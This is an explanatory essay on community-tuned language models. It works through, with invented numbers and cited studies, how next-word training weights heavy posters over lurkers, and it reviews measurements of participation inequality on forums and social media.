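# Whose values does a model fine-tuned on a community's posts represent?

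## Community-tuned models and three answers to whose values they carry

A community-tuned model is a language model trained further on one online community's posts, or on material derived from them, so that its answers resemble those the community would give. Researchers can then question the model much as a pollster questions people. But in most online communities, a few members write most of the content (a pattern called participation inequality) and many others only read. It is therefore an open question whose views the model's answers reflect when someone asks it what the community thinks.

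He, Chu and colleagues (2024) set out in *Community-Cross-Instruct* to build models that would answer policy questions in the manner of five political subreddits, which are topical forums on the site Reddit. On taxing legal marijuana, the answer for r/Liberal was that the taxes should fund public services and health initiatives. The answer for r/Conservative was to avoid high taxes because they would strengthen black markets, and for r/Anarcho_Capitalism it was minimal taxes or none. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, wrote these answers from samples of each forum's posts, and He and colleagues used them as training examples. A model tuned on the r/Conservative set will probably say something similar about marijuana, but that doesn't show that most people on r/Conservative would agree.

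Opinion research is the most obvious use for such models, because surveys are slow and expensive and reach some groups badly. He and colleagues also tuned models on diet forums, including one for people with eating disorders. Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022), in *CommunityLM*, tuned models on partisan tweets so that Americans could probe the other side's worldview. Moderation is a second use. Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *VASTU*, propose using a model that recognises what a particular community values to pick out good contributions for newcomers or reorder a feed. Lin and Wei (2026), in *CommunityBench*, focus on personalised assistants. They see fitting a model to a community as a middle ground between one model for everybody and a separate model for each user, which is expensive and needs more data than most users supply.

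### Training and prompting

Every language model starts with pretraining, in which developers adjust its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make it better at predicting what comes next in an enormous body of text. *The persona selection model*, a short account by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, likens the result to a very sophisticated autocomplete engine. The text includes web forums, and Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that to continue a forum thread well, a model has to simulate the participants, including their goals, personalities and writing styles. Developers usually then post-train the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant, which teaches it to answer questions helpfully. So before a model is fine-tuned on a community's posts, it has already learned a good deal, often including some picture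 of the community itself.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen body of text. In the simplest case, that text is the community's raw posts, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the words members wrote more likely. The resulting model is good at writing more posts but poor at answering multiple-choice questions, which it may treat as the start of another post. Researchers therefore typically give it the start of a sentence ("A tax on marijuana is") and collect many completions. In *RedditPersona*, Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026) keep the members' own words but arrange them as conversations. The model is given a label naming the community, a post and the comments leading up to a reply, and is trained to produce the reply a member gave.

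Instruction tuning uses pairs of requests and responses instead. He et al. sorted posts by topic and gave GPT-4o a batch of 50 from each forum. They told it to write questions that the forums would answer differently, along with each forum's answer, using only those posts. They then tuned a model on this digest, which has one answer per forum to each question, rather than on the posts themselves. Because they asked GPT-4o for contrast, the digest may well exaggerate the differences between the forums.

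Prompting does not change the model's parameters. The researcher asks a general model to choose the option that, in He and colleagues' wording, "best aligns with the opinions of members" of a named subreddit. Silicon sampling, which uses a model's answers in place of those of human survey respondents, often works this way. The answer draws on what the model learned in pretraining, where a forum's own posts are mixed with what outsiders have written about it, and He and colleagues warn that it can also reflect stereotypes. A researcher can also paste posts into the prompt (He and colleagues tried 300 comments at a time), which supplies the members' own words without further training.

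### The typical member, the heaviest posters, or neither

The optimistic answer is that a community-tuned model reflects the typical member. People choose their forums, and those who dislike what they read can leave. Lin and Wei base their case for community-level models on the premise that members of a social cluster hold broadly similar values, so pooling many noisy contributions brings out what the members share. If that is right, it hardly matters who writes the posts, because the silent members would have written much the same thing.

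One answer is that the model carries the values of the heaviest posters, who write far more than most others who post. A model can learn about a community only from text, so it learns nothing from lurkers, who read but do not post, and gets another example from every comment a heavy poster writes. If heavy posters also have unusual opinions (if they are angrier about taxes, say, or better informed about them), the model will lean toward those opinions. Collecting more posts from the same forum will not correct this, because the same people will have written most of those too.

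The model may also reflect neither. Heavy posters write for an audience and leave out some of what they think. The tuning may be too light to override tendencies from pretraining or from the model's training as a polite assistant. If a second model summarised the posts, its interpretation also affects the result. The result could be an opinion that hardly anyone on the forum holds, such as a caricature of the forum's views or something blander than any member would endorse.

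### Three averages

Testing these answers requires specifying what to compare the model's output with. Suppose the view in question is that marijuana should carry a high tax, and we ignore posts on other subjects. The *member average* is the share of all members, including lurkers, who hold this view. The *author average* is the share of authors who hold it, with each counted once. The *post average* is the share of posts that express it, so authors count once for each post they write.

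In symbols, let h be 1 for a member who holds the view and 0 for one who does not, let n be the number of posts that the member writes, and let e be the share of those posts that express the view. Then:

- member average = (sum of h over all members) ÷ (number of members)
- author average = (sum of h over authors) ÷ (number of authors)
- post average = (sum of n × e over authors) ÷ (sum of n over authors)

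The author average leaves out lurkers, so it differs from the member average only if lurkers and authors differ in how often they hold the view. The post average weights authors by how much they post and counts the opinions they write (e) instead of those they hold (h). A gap between the author and post averages can therefore come from a few prolific people with unusual opinions, or from self-silencing, in which people keep back an opinion they hold, typically because they expect the group to disagree. The size of the gap is not enough to determine which cause is responsible.

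If the typical-member answer is correct, a model's responses should fall near the member average. If the heavy-poster answer is correct, they should fall near the post average. A test can separate these two answers only when the two averages differ. "Neither" means that the responses fall well away from both. A model that matched the author average would not fit neatly under any of the three answers. It would represent the typical contributor, so posting more would not increase anyone's influence, but lurkers would still have none.

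### When there is no typical member

All this assumes that some members hold the community's average view, which may not be true in a divided community. If half of a forum wants a heavy marijuana tax and the other half wants none, a model that recommends a moderate tax matches the average but represents neither half.

The problem gets worse when there are several questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes three judges who agree that a defendant is liable for breach of contract only if he had an obligation not to do something and did it anyway. The first judge thinks both conditions hold and finds him liable. The second thinks he did it but had no such obligation. The third thinks he had the obligation but did not do it.

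| | Was he obliged? | Did he do it? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

No judge holds the combination in the bottom row, and it contradicts the law that all three accept. Similarly, a model that gave the majority answer to each question in a long survey could be accurate on every question and still produce an inconsistent set of answers that no forum member holds.

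One solution is to ask the model for the spread of opinion instead of a single answer. Lin and Wei distinguish the task of picking the option a community prefers from the task of predicting how support divides among all the options. He and colleagues put each multiple-choice question to a tuned model 20 times and kept the most frequent answer, which discards any disagreement among the 20. They acknowledge that a single answer cannot convey the range of opinion in a community, and that their method may leave out members in the minority.

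### Four things that "values" can mean

So far "values" has meant the opinions people hold, and on one philosophical account a group's opinion consists only of its members' opinions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* calls this the simple summative account, on which a group believes something if and only if "all or most of the members" believe it. Anyone who takes this view would naturally measure a group's opinion by the average of its members' opinions. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objects with the case of a philosophy department in which everybody thinks eating meat is immoral but nobody says so, for fear of how colleagues and students would react. We would hardly say that the department believes it. If Gilbert is right, a forum's view can reasonably be understood as the view its members voice, and a model that reproduces the posts but misses private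 opinion is not simply wrong. A pollster who wants to know how the members will vote still needs their private opinions.

The norms a group rewards differ from both the opinions its members hold and the opinions they express. Reddit's readers vote comments up or down, and Goyal and colleagues treat upvotes as signs of local approval rather than general quality, since a sensible comment may repeat what someone else in the thread has said, and one community may penalise what another values. Members can also approve of a comment without agreeing with it, as when someone upvotes a careful argument for a tax he opposes. And as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* notes, some norms persist although they are widely unpopular, so a group's members may not like even a norm that the group enforces every day. For a moderator, the norms may matter most, whatever members privately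 think.

The remaining sense is style of speech, which is probably the easiest to mistake for the others. In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe how someone might express disagreement through sarcasm ("well, what a promising start") or through blunt criticism with emojis. A model tuned to imitate that person's replies can pick up the emojis and negative words but still miss the point the person would have made. Wu and colleagues also distinguish a person's values from their stance on a given occasion, since someone who values honesty may still tell a child that Santa Claus is real.

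On a hypothetical forum, most members would accept a modest marijuana tax, but most posts on the subject attack it, and the comments that get upvoted cite figures. A model tuned on the forum's posts produces a furious, jargon-filled attack on the tax with no figures in it. This output matches the forum's style and the opinion that members express, but not the opinion that most of them hold or the kind of argument that they reward. A regular reader might well find it convincing, since readers notice style first.

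### Who counts as a member

The member average also depends on who counts as a member, which forums do not clearly define. A subscriber may have joined years ago, and a reader may visit daily without subscribing. Voters influence what others see without having to post, and someone who posts may be a regular or a stranger who came to start an argument. In September 2025, Reddit replaced its public member counts with counts of visitors and contributions. According to Tubefilter (2025), the company reasoned that subscriber numbers often reflected a forum's age more than its current activity. Reddit also noted, in a statement quoted by Social Media Today, that people can mostly post or comment without being members.

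Each definition gives a different population, and quite possibly a different average. Counting subscribers includes people who lost interest long ago, and with them whatever the forum stood for when they joined. Counting everyone who posts includes hostile visitors, such as a liberal who goes to r/Conservative to argue for higher taxes. Counting votes gives some lurkers a say, but only over what others have written. Lin and Wei's community profiles work roughly this way, since a language model wrote them from the 50 most upvoted posts in each subreddit, so voters determined which posts it used.

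Researchers who tune models often decide who counts as a member of a community by filtering the data. Ghaffari and colleagues kept only users with at least ten comments spread over at least two of the subreddits they had collected, which left 301,429 people. That rule excludes every lurker. It also excludes someone who has written a thousand comments in one of those subreddits and none in the others, though the other regulars there would surely call that person a member. The researchers then grouped the remaining users in five alternative ways: by subreddit, by overlap in the subreddits they used, by similarity of what they wrote, by a blend of overlap and similarity, and by who replied to whom. The subreddit grouping assigned each person to the subreddit where they were most active. The reply grouping could put two people who argue constantly in the same community, even if they dislike each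 other's politics.

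## What training on posts aims at, worked out with numbers

Once a researcher has decided who belongs to a community and collected its members' posts, the training objective determines how much each person's writing counts. Under ideal conditions, training a model to predict the next word pulls it towards the post average.

What training on posts aims at can be far from what the members think, as an invented forum shows. The forum has 1,000 members, and every post is about the marijuana tax. View A is that the tax should be high, and view B is that it should not.

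| Group | Members | Posts each | Total posts | Members who hold view A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lurkers | 900 | 0 | 0 | 360 (40%) |
| Light posters | 90 | 5 | 450 | 45 (50%) |
| Heavy posters | 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 8 (80%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | | 2,450 | 413 (41.3%) |

The member average is 41.3%. Of the 100 authors, 53 hold view A, so the author average is 53%. Of those 53, 45 wrote 5 posts each and 8 wrote 200 each, for a total of 1,825 of the 2,450 posts, so the post average is 74.5%. Most members oppose a high tax, but posts in favour outnumber posts against by nearly three to one.

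These figures assume that every post expresses its author's real view. If the 45 light posters who hold view B stopped posting about it, the post average would rise to 82% even though nobody had changed their mind, and a model would learn from the remaining posts.

### Why next-word training matches frequencies

At each step of training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over the training text, which is called the cross-entropy.

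To see where that leads, suppose each post consists of a single token, A or B. If a fraction f of the posts are A, and the model gives A the probability q, then

average loss = −f × ln(q) − (1 − f) × ln(1 − q)

The loss is lowest where its slope with respect to q is zero, which happens when f ÷ q = (1 − f) ÷ (1 − q). The only solution is q = f. On the invented forum f is 74.5%, and other values of q do worse:

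| Probability the model gives view A | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 41.3% (member average) | 0.795 |
| 53% (author average) | 0.666 |
| 74.5% (post average) | 0.568 |
| 95% | 0.802 |

A model that started out matching the members' opinions exactly would therefore move away from them during training, because doing so lowers the loss.

The same holds for any number of possible tokens. Cross-entropy is the entropy of the training data, which measures how unpredictable the data are, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the data. Training cannot change the entropy, so minimising cross-entropy is equivalent to minimising the divergence, as *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) shows. The divergence is zero only when the model's probabilities equal those frequencies.

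A different penalty could have a different target. But according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), the logarithm is essentially the only penalty that meets two conditions. It depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and the forecaster can minimise its average only by stating the true probabilities.

### A mixture of authors

Real posts have many tokens. The probability of a whole post is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so the same reasoning applies to whole posts. Let pᵢ(x) be the probability that a post by author i reads x, let nᵢ be the number of posts that author i wrote, and let N be the total. A post picked at random from the training data comes from author i with probability nᵢ ÷ N. The distribution that the model aims at is therefore

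p(x) = sum over authors of (nᵢ ÷ N) × pᵢ(x)

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) derived the equal-weight version for chess in *Transcendence*. They assumed that the move in each position was chosen by a player picked at random, with an equal chance for each player. Given unlimited data and a fully flexible model, cross-entropy training ends at the plain average of the players' choices. On a forum, each member's share of the posts replaces the equal chance. In the example, each heavy poster has a weight of 8.2%, each light poster 0.2% and each lurker zero. The ten heavy posters, 1% of the members, together have 82% of the weight.

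Sampling from the mixture is like picking an author according to these weights and letting that person write a post, so about three in four of the model's posts would call for a high tax and the rest would oppose one. The model would not propose a compromise, such as a moderate tax, unless some authors had proposed it. The formula also applies to style. *SoK* (2023), a survey of what language models memorise, uses it to describe a model's prose as a blend of the prose of the authors it was trained on.

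If a forum covers several subjects, each poster's weight on a subject depends on their share of the posts about it. Suppose the heavy posters each wrote only 20 of their 200 posts about the tax and the rest about growing tomatoes, while the light posters wrote only about the tax. The heavy posters would still write most of the forum's posts, but of the 650 posts about the tax, 385 (59.2%) would express view A.

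Post length can matter too. A long post may mention the tax several times, and each mention gives the model another example of what follows words like "a tax on marijuana is". When a researcher starts a prompt with those words, the people who used them most often influence the completion most, so people who write long posts gain some influence even if they post no more often than others.

### When heavy posting changes the average

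Participation inequality makes the post average differ from the author average only if heavy and light posters hold view A in different proportions.

Let n be the number of posts by an author, and let v be 1 if that author holds view A and 0 otherwise. The post average is mean(n × v) ÷ mean(n), and the author average is mean(v), with all the means taken over the 100 authors. The covariance of n and v, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is mean(n × v) − mean(n) × mean(v). Substituting this into the post average gives

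post average − author average = Cov(n, v) ÷ mean(n)

In the example, mean(n × v) is 18.25, mean(n) is 24.5 and mean(v) is 0.53. The covariance of n and v is therefore 18.25 − 24.5 × 0.53 = 5.265. Dividing it by mean(n) gives 0.215, or 21.5 percentage points, which is the gap between 53% and 74.5%.

Alipourfard, Nettasinghe and colleagues (2019), in *Friendship Paradox Biases Perceptions in Directed Networks*, derived the same identity with followers in place of posts, to explain why opinions popular among well-followed people look more common than they are. They also rewrote it as a product, which for posts is

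gap = correlation of n and v × (standard deviation of n ÷ mean of n) × standard deviation of v

The correlation between posting volume and opinion in the example is only 0.18. It still produces a gap of more than 21 points because posting is so uneven that its standard deviation, 58.5 posts, is about 2.4 times its mean. Uneven posting would create no gap if volume and opinion were uncorrelated, but it widens the gap when they are correlated.

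The identity also holds for the whole membership if we count lurkers as members with n = 0. The mean is then 2.45 posts per member, the covariance is 0.813, and the gap between the post average and the member average is 33.2 points. Of those points, 11.7 come from the fact that lurkers don't post, and the other 21.5 come from differences in how much authors post.

Biostatisticians call this problem informative cluster size. Seaman, Pavlou and Copas (2014), in *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative*, give the example of dental patients. Patients with fewer teeth tend to have teeth in worse condition, so an average that counts each patient once differs from one that counts each tooth once. Patients with no teeth correspond to lurkers and affect neither average.

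### The effective number of authors

Even when volume and opinion have no general connection, a few heavy posters can make the post average erratic. A standard way to measure this is the effective sample size, which *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (2021) traces to Kish (1965). It is the number of equally weighted people who would give an average as stable as the weighted one. For a forum, it is

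effective number of authors = (sum of n)² ÷ (sum of n²)

In the example, 90 authors write 5 posts each and 10 write 200 each, for a total of 2,450. The effective number of authors is the square of that total divided by the sum of each author's squared post count, which gives 2,450² ÷ (90 × 5² + 10 × 200²) = 6,002,500 ÷ 402,250, or about 15. It would be 100 if everyone posted equally. One heavy poster who changed sides would move the post average by 8.2 percentage points, while a light poster would move it by 0.2.

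Suppose that many forums drew their authors at random from one population in which 53% hold view A, and that heavy posters were no more likely to hold it than anyone else. A forum's average would typically miss 53% by about 5 points with 100 equally weighted authors, and by about 13 points with an effective 15 authors. Models tuned on two such forums could disagree sharply, and a researcher might mistake chance differences in who posted most for a difference in culture.

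More data from the same people would make matters slightly worse. If the heavy posters each wrote 400 posts instead of 200, the training set would nearly double, but the effective number of authors would fall to about 12.

### What decoding does to the mixture

A trained model supplies probabilities, and software uses them to choose tokens, a step called decoding. With a common setting, the temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1 ÷ T and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures favour tokens that were already likely. In greedy decoding, the software always takes the most likely token.

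If each view were a single output, a temperature of 0.5 would square the two probabilities, giving 0.555 for view A and 0.065 for view B. After rescaling so that the two sum to 1, view A would have a probability of 89.5%.

| Decoding | Answers that favour view A |
|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 74.5% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 82.2% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 89.5% |
| Greedy | 100% |

The members of this forum would vote against a high tax by 587 to 413, but a model fine-tuned on their posts would recommend one every time with greedy decoding.

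Zhang and colleagues show that sampling at a low temperature acts as a majority vote among the people in the training data. They trained a model on chess games by players rated no higher than 1,000, and at a temperature of 0.001 it played at a rating of around 1,500, probably because the players made different mistakes, many of which the vote removed. This is useful in chess, but with opinions the vote removes minority views, and on a forum it counts posts rather than people.

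Researchers can also hold such a vote after decoding, as He and colleagues did by keeping the most common of 20 answers. This comes close to greedy decoding. On the invented forum, 20 answers at temperature 1 would have a majority for view A about 98% of the time. Jiang and colleagues instead drew 1,000 completions per prompt at temperature 1 and averaged their sentiment, which lets the minority affect the score. But Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* that instruction-tuned models often give the same answer repeatedly, so even sampling at temperature 1 may miss the minority.

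The table also assumes that each view is a single output, but people can express a view in many ways. Suppose that supporters of the tax divide evenly among four phrasings, each with a probability of 18.6%, while opponents all use one slogan, with a probability of 25.5%. If the phrasings differ from the first word, greedy decoding picks the minority's slogan every time. At a temperature of 0.5, view A gets 68%, which is less than its share of the posts. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) describes the same effect in arithmetic, where a correct answer can be favored simply because the wrong answers are divided among many forms.

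### How closely real training follows the arithmetic

The derivation assumes unlimited data and a model that can fit any pattern. Experiments with contradictory training texts give some idea of how real models compare with this ideal, though most of these experiments concern facts rather than opinions.

Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on maths problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the wrong solutions followed a single consistent rule, the models usually divided their probability almost evenly between the two answers, as the derivation predicts. The correct answer got 44% to 49% in models of up to 86 million parameters, and 49% to 51% in models of 418 million to 3 billion. When the errors were random, the correct answer got more probability in an 86-million-parameter model than its share of the training solutions. It got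 59% with one random error per problem. With four per problem, it made up 20% of the solutions but got 36% of the probability.

If opinions behave like this, a faction that always makes the same argument will get more than its share, and people who each argue in their own way will get less. That would probably help prolific campaigners, but nobody has shown that the result for arithmetic also holds for politics.

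Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, started from existing models, which is closer to how researchers make a community-tuned model. They continued training four of them on biographies of invented people, half of whom had two biographies that disagreed about a university or employer. On average, the models gave the two versions nearly equal probabilities, such as 0.43 and 0.41 in GPT-2 XL and 0.37 and 0.37 in Qwen3-4B, and the rest went to answers in neither biography. But the favored answer often changed with the wording of the prompt. Across five wordings, each of the two answers ranked first at least once for 49% of the people in GPT-2 XL and for about two-thirds in the other models. The researchers tested only equal splits, so their results do not show whether an answer given in 74.5% of the posts would get a probability near 74.5%.

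*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) provides the closest evidence on opinions. It compares three ways of tuning Llama-2-7B on survey results. Training on only the most popular answer to each question predicted the spread of opinion worst. Training on many answers sampled in proportion to people's responses did much better, but not as well as training on the percentages themselves. A forum's posts resemble the sampled answers, so tuning on them should bring the model closer to the spread of posted opinion without quite matching it.

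Errors of this kind need not cancel out. *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) shows theoretically that in recommendation systems built on transformers, the design behind most language models, small differences in frequency can grow into much larger differences in what users see. A similar effect in a community-tuned model would push its answers beyond the post average.

Limited training has a more predictable effect, because it leaves some of the starting model's views in place. Suppose the starting model favours view A 30% of the time and tuning closes half the distance to the post average. The tuned model will then favour view A about 52% of the time. This is close to the author average of 53%, so a researcher might conclude that the model weighted every author equally. The researcher would have to question the model before tuning as well as after to rule that out.

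A model trained for a long time may copy posts. Jiang and colleagues trained their models on the same tweets ten times over, and between 65% and 70% of the tweets the models then generated from one type of prompt already appeared in the training data. Copying can still produce the mixture, since a program that repeated posts at random would reproduce the post average perfectly. But a researcher would learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn by counting the posts.

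### Filters, other topics and prompts

Researchers usually clean the data before training, which can change how much each person counts. Jiang and colleagues dropped every tweet shorter than ten tokens, which reduces the influence of people who write brief remarks. Requiring at least ten comments per person, as Ghaffari and colleagues did, would remove all 90 light posters from the invented forum and raise the post average to 80%.

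Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, can either reduce or increase heavy posters' share of the data. If half of each heavy poster's 200 posts were copies of the other half, removing the copies would lower the post average to 70.7%. But if 30 light posters had each written "Just tax it", deduplication might keep only one of those posts and discard the opinions of the other 29 people. A researcher can also set the weights deliberately.

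Filters seem to matter less in the huge text collections used for pretraining. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that differently curated collections had similar political profiles, with an average correlation of 0.96. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all of them, although the ratio varied from 1.6 to 6.2. A rule that removes 90 of a forum's 100 authors is far more drastic than most filtering of web pages. The study also found a correlation of 0.91 between one base model's political stance and that of its training text, which supports the broader idea that models follow their data. The model could still be consistently more or less extreme than the text, because a high correlation only shows that the two vary together.

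Weighting posts topic by topic also assumes that posts on one subject don't change the model's opinions on others. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tuned GPT-4.1 on right-leaning or left-leaning answers about economics and found matching shifts on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste. Tuning shifted the model's answers more than putting the same examples in a prompt did. So 1,825 posts in favour of a high tax might change a model's answers about policing, even if the forum's members disagree about policing or never mention it. The training objective gives no direct guidance on subjects that nobody has posted about, as *Stability as a Liability* (2026) points out, so the model's answers there depend on its opinions before tuning and on how it generalises.

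A prompt can change each author's weight after training. The model continues a prompt as its likely authors would, so each author's weight becomes proportional to nᵢ × pᵢ(prompt), the number of posts in which that author would have used those words. Suppose that light posters begin 20% of their posts with "I don't usually post here, but", and heavy posters begin 0.1% of theirs that way. That makes 90 posts by light posters and 2 by heavy posters. If the habit is unrelated to opinions on tax, the model will continue the phrase in favour of view A about 51% of the time. If the prompt were instead a piece of jargon that appears in 60% of heavy posters' posts and 10% of light posters', the figure would be 79%.

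*SoK* describes work finding that, under certain technical conditions, a long enough prompt can bring out any single component of the mixture. A researcher could use such a prompt to elicit the light posters' views, or could accidentally elicit the heavy posters' views by writing questions in the forum's slang. Neither prompt would elicit the views of the 900 lurkers, because they wrote no posts.

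## Counts of who writes the posts

The invented forum, with its 900 lurkers, 90 light posters and 10 heavy posters, follows a well-known rule of thumb. Nielsen (2006), a web usability consultant, wrote in *The 90-9-1 Rule for Participation Inequality* that participation "often more or less" fits a pattern in which 90% of users only read, 9% contribute now and then, and 1% account for most contributions. Nielsen (2024), in *UX Roundup*, traced the rule to Will Hill's work at Bell Communications Research in the early 1990s and gave a stronger version, in which the 1% write about 90% of the material and the 9% write the rest.

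According to the rule, most members are silent and a tiny group writes most of the posts. Researchers can test both claims with posting logs, which record what each account wrote and when.

### Two tests of the rule

Van Mierlo (2014), *The 1% Rule in Four Digital Health Social Networks*, counted 578,349 posts by 63,990 registered members of four support forums, for problem drinking, depression, panic disorder and giving up smoking. The most active 1% wrote 73.6% of the posts, the next 9% wrote 24.7%, and the other 90% wrote 1.7%. Van Mierlo concluded that the 1% rule held. But 89% of the posts came from the smoking forum, so the combined figures mostly describe that one. On the other three, the top 1% wrote between 59% and 63% of the posts, which is a majority but far from 90%.

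Van Mierlo called the least active 90% of members lurkers, but about 6,000 of them did post, averaging fewer than two posts each. In all, 12,409 members (19.4%) posted at least once. Anyone could also read the forums without registering, and the study could not count those readers, so the share of readers who never posted must have been higher than 80.6%.

Contrary to the first half of the rule, most members of one Swedish Facebook group wrote something. *Using a Facebook Forum to Cope With Narcolepsy After Pandemrix Vaccination* (Blomberg, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) examines a group for people who developed narcolepsy, a sleep disorder, after a swine flu vaccination, and for their relatives. Of its 774 members, 462 (59.7%) started or joined a discussion between 2010 and 2016. They shared the experience of a rare illness and needed advice about treatment and compensation, which probably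 explains why so many wrote. Yet ten members started 42% of the discussions and wrote 35% of the comments. Most members of a community can post while a handful still write much of its text, so a researcher has to measure how many members post separately from how much each one writes.

### News comments in South Korea

A much larger count covers the comment sections of Naver News, South Korea's biggest news aggregator. Kim and Noh (2026), in *Disproportionate Voices*, collected 260 million comments that 6.2 million users wrote between January 2008 and September 2020. They took only the most visible comments, excluding replies, on each day's 30 most-read articles in each of six subject areas. On average, the most active 10% of commenters wrote 50.1% of the comments and the least active 40% wrote 15.0%.

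To compare subjects, Kim and Noh borrowed two measures of income inequality. The Gini index takes the average gap between the post counts of two people picked at random and divides it by twice the average post count:

Gini = mean of |nᵢ − nⱼ| ÷ (2 × mean of n)

The Gini coefficient is 0 when everybody writes the same amount and close to 1 when one person out of many writes everything. Among the 100 authors on the invented forum, the average gap between two authors is 35.1 posts and the average count is 24.5, so the Gini, which is the gap divided by twice the average count, is 35.1 ÷ 49, or 0.72. The simpler Palma index divides the share of posts written by the top 10% of authors by the share written by the bottom 40%. It is 10 for the invented forum and about 3.3 for Naver's averages. Kim and Noh used the Palma to examine the extremes, because the Gini responds mostly to the middle of the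 distribution and can be the same for two very different distributions.

Politics was the most unequal subject on both indices, while technology and lifestyle news were among the least. Inequality was also higher on more widely read articles. An earlier version of the study, Kim and Noh (2025), found that inequality rose in the weeks before the 2012 presidential election and the 2016 impeachment of President Park Geun-hye, and it seems to have stayed high into the 2017 election. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to tune a model to answer political questions, since the most relevant text, from the months around major political events, is also the text most dominated by a few people.

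Of the top 10% of commenters in a given month, 64% were still in the top 10% the next month, and 13% stayed there for the whole following year.

Kim and Noh also asked whether frequent commenters write differently. They trained a classifier on labelled Korean comments and applied it to a 1% sample from each of three groups. "Uncivil" comments contain profanity or personal attacks, and "hateful" ones target a social group.

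| Commenters | Civil | Uncivil | Hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active 40% | 61.0% | 33.2% | 5.8% |
| Top 10%, without the top 1% | 44.2% | 44.2% | 11.6% |
| Most active 1% | 40.0% | 44.8% | 15.2% |

The exact levels of hateful comments are uncertain because Korean commenters disguise insults with abbreviations and wordplay that a classifier can miss. But four other classifiers also detected hateful comments more often among more active users.

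Posting volume and hostility therefore rise together, so by the covariance identity the average comment is more hostile than the average commenter. Across the three samples combined, about 58% of comments were uncivil or hateful. Weighting each group by its number of people instead gives about 42%. Both figures leave out the half of commenters between the groups, and the second treats everyone in a group as equally hostile, so the 16-point gap is only approximate. Still, a model tuned on these comments would probably be ruder than the typical commenter, though this is a difference in tone rather than opinion.

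The evidence that concentration makes a discussion hostile is less clear. Within a subject area, a doubling of the Palma index was associated with hostility about 3.9 percentage points higher. But nearly all of the month-to-month change in hostility came from the same groups writing more or fewer hostile comments, rather than from changes in how much each group wrote.

### Twitter, TikTok and Reddit

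Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked survey respondents for their Twitter handles, so its counts include people who have an account but never tweet. Pew's *Sizing Up Twitter Users* (Wojcik and Hughes, 2019) studied 2,791 American adults and estimated that the most active 10% wrote 80% of all tweets by US adults. The median user tweeted twice a month, while the median user in the top 10% tweeted 138 times a month.

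Pew Research Center's *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter* later counted tweets from 917 public accounts from June to September 2021. The most active 25% of accounts produced 97% of the tweets, and the median number of tweets for the rest was zero. Of the top group's posts, 14% were original tweets, 33% were replies, and 49% were retweets, which repeat someone else's words. If a researcher keeps retweets in the training data, a text gains weight each time someone passes it on, so a popular author can gain influence over the model without writing more. Dropping retweets discards about half of what the heavy users posted.

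Both counts date from before Twitter changed owner and was renamed X. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports a newer count for Community Notes, the short corrections that volunteers attach to other people's posts on X. The top 1% of authors wrote 28% of the notes and the top 10% wrote 58%, with a Gini coefficient of 0.68. Writing corrections is a more specialised activity than posting, so authorship of ordinary posts could be more or less concentrated than this.

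Pew Research Center found in 2024 that the top 25% of American adult TikTok users made 98% of the publicly accessible videos, and that about half of users had never posted one. Nielsen calculated from these shares that users in the top quarter post, on average, 147 times as many videos as other users.

Posting on Reddit was surprisingly equal in one recent count. For *Social Simulacra in the Wild*, Goyal, Pal and colleagues (2026) collected every post and comment in five subreddits over two weeks in January and February 2026. The 81,083 authors had a Gini coefficient of 0.47, the top 1% wrote only 13.5% of the material, and about 63% of authors posted only once. The Gini was 0.46 in r/offmychest, where people vent or confess, and in r/technology, but it was 0.70 in r/consciousness. A rule of thumb for all of Reddit would therefore be a poor guide to the particular forum a researcher wants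 to model.

### Toxic comments and the people who write them

Readers who see only the posts tend to misjudge how many people wrote them. *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies of 1,090 Americans. On average, participants guessed that about 43% of active Reddit accounts had posted a severely toxic comment during an 18-month period. The actual figure, from an earlier analysis of Reddit data, was 3.1%. Participants also guessed that 47% of Facebook users had shared false news, when 8.5% had.

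Participants knew what counted as toxic. In one of the studies, 185 people sorted 20 real comments much as the classifier had, but still guessed that 45% of accounts had posted toxic comments. Participants in the first study were also nearly right about volume, guessing that the toxic accounts wrote 38% of everything on Reddit, toxic or not, when the actual share was 33%. Participants overestimated the number of people, apparently because they took a large amount of text to be the work of many people. Anyone who reads a community-tuned model's output as a sample of the community's members could make the same mistake.

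The 3.1% figure counts an account only if it posted a comment that nine in ten people would find hateful, aggressive and disrespectful. If the threshold is five in ten, the share of accounts rises to 33.1%, and the guesses are only about 8 points too high. People overestimated the share at every threshold Lee and colleagues tried, but the size of the error varied widely.

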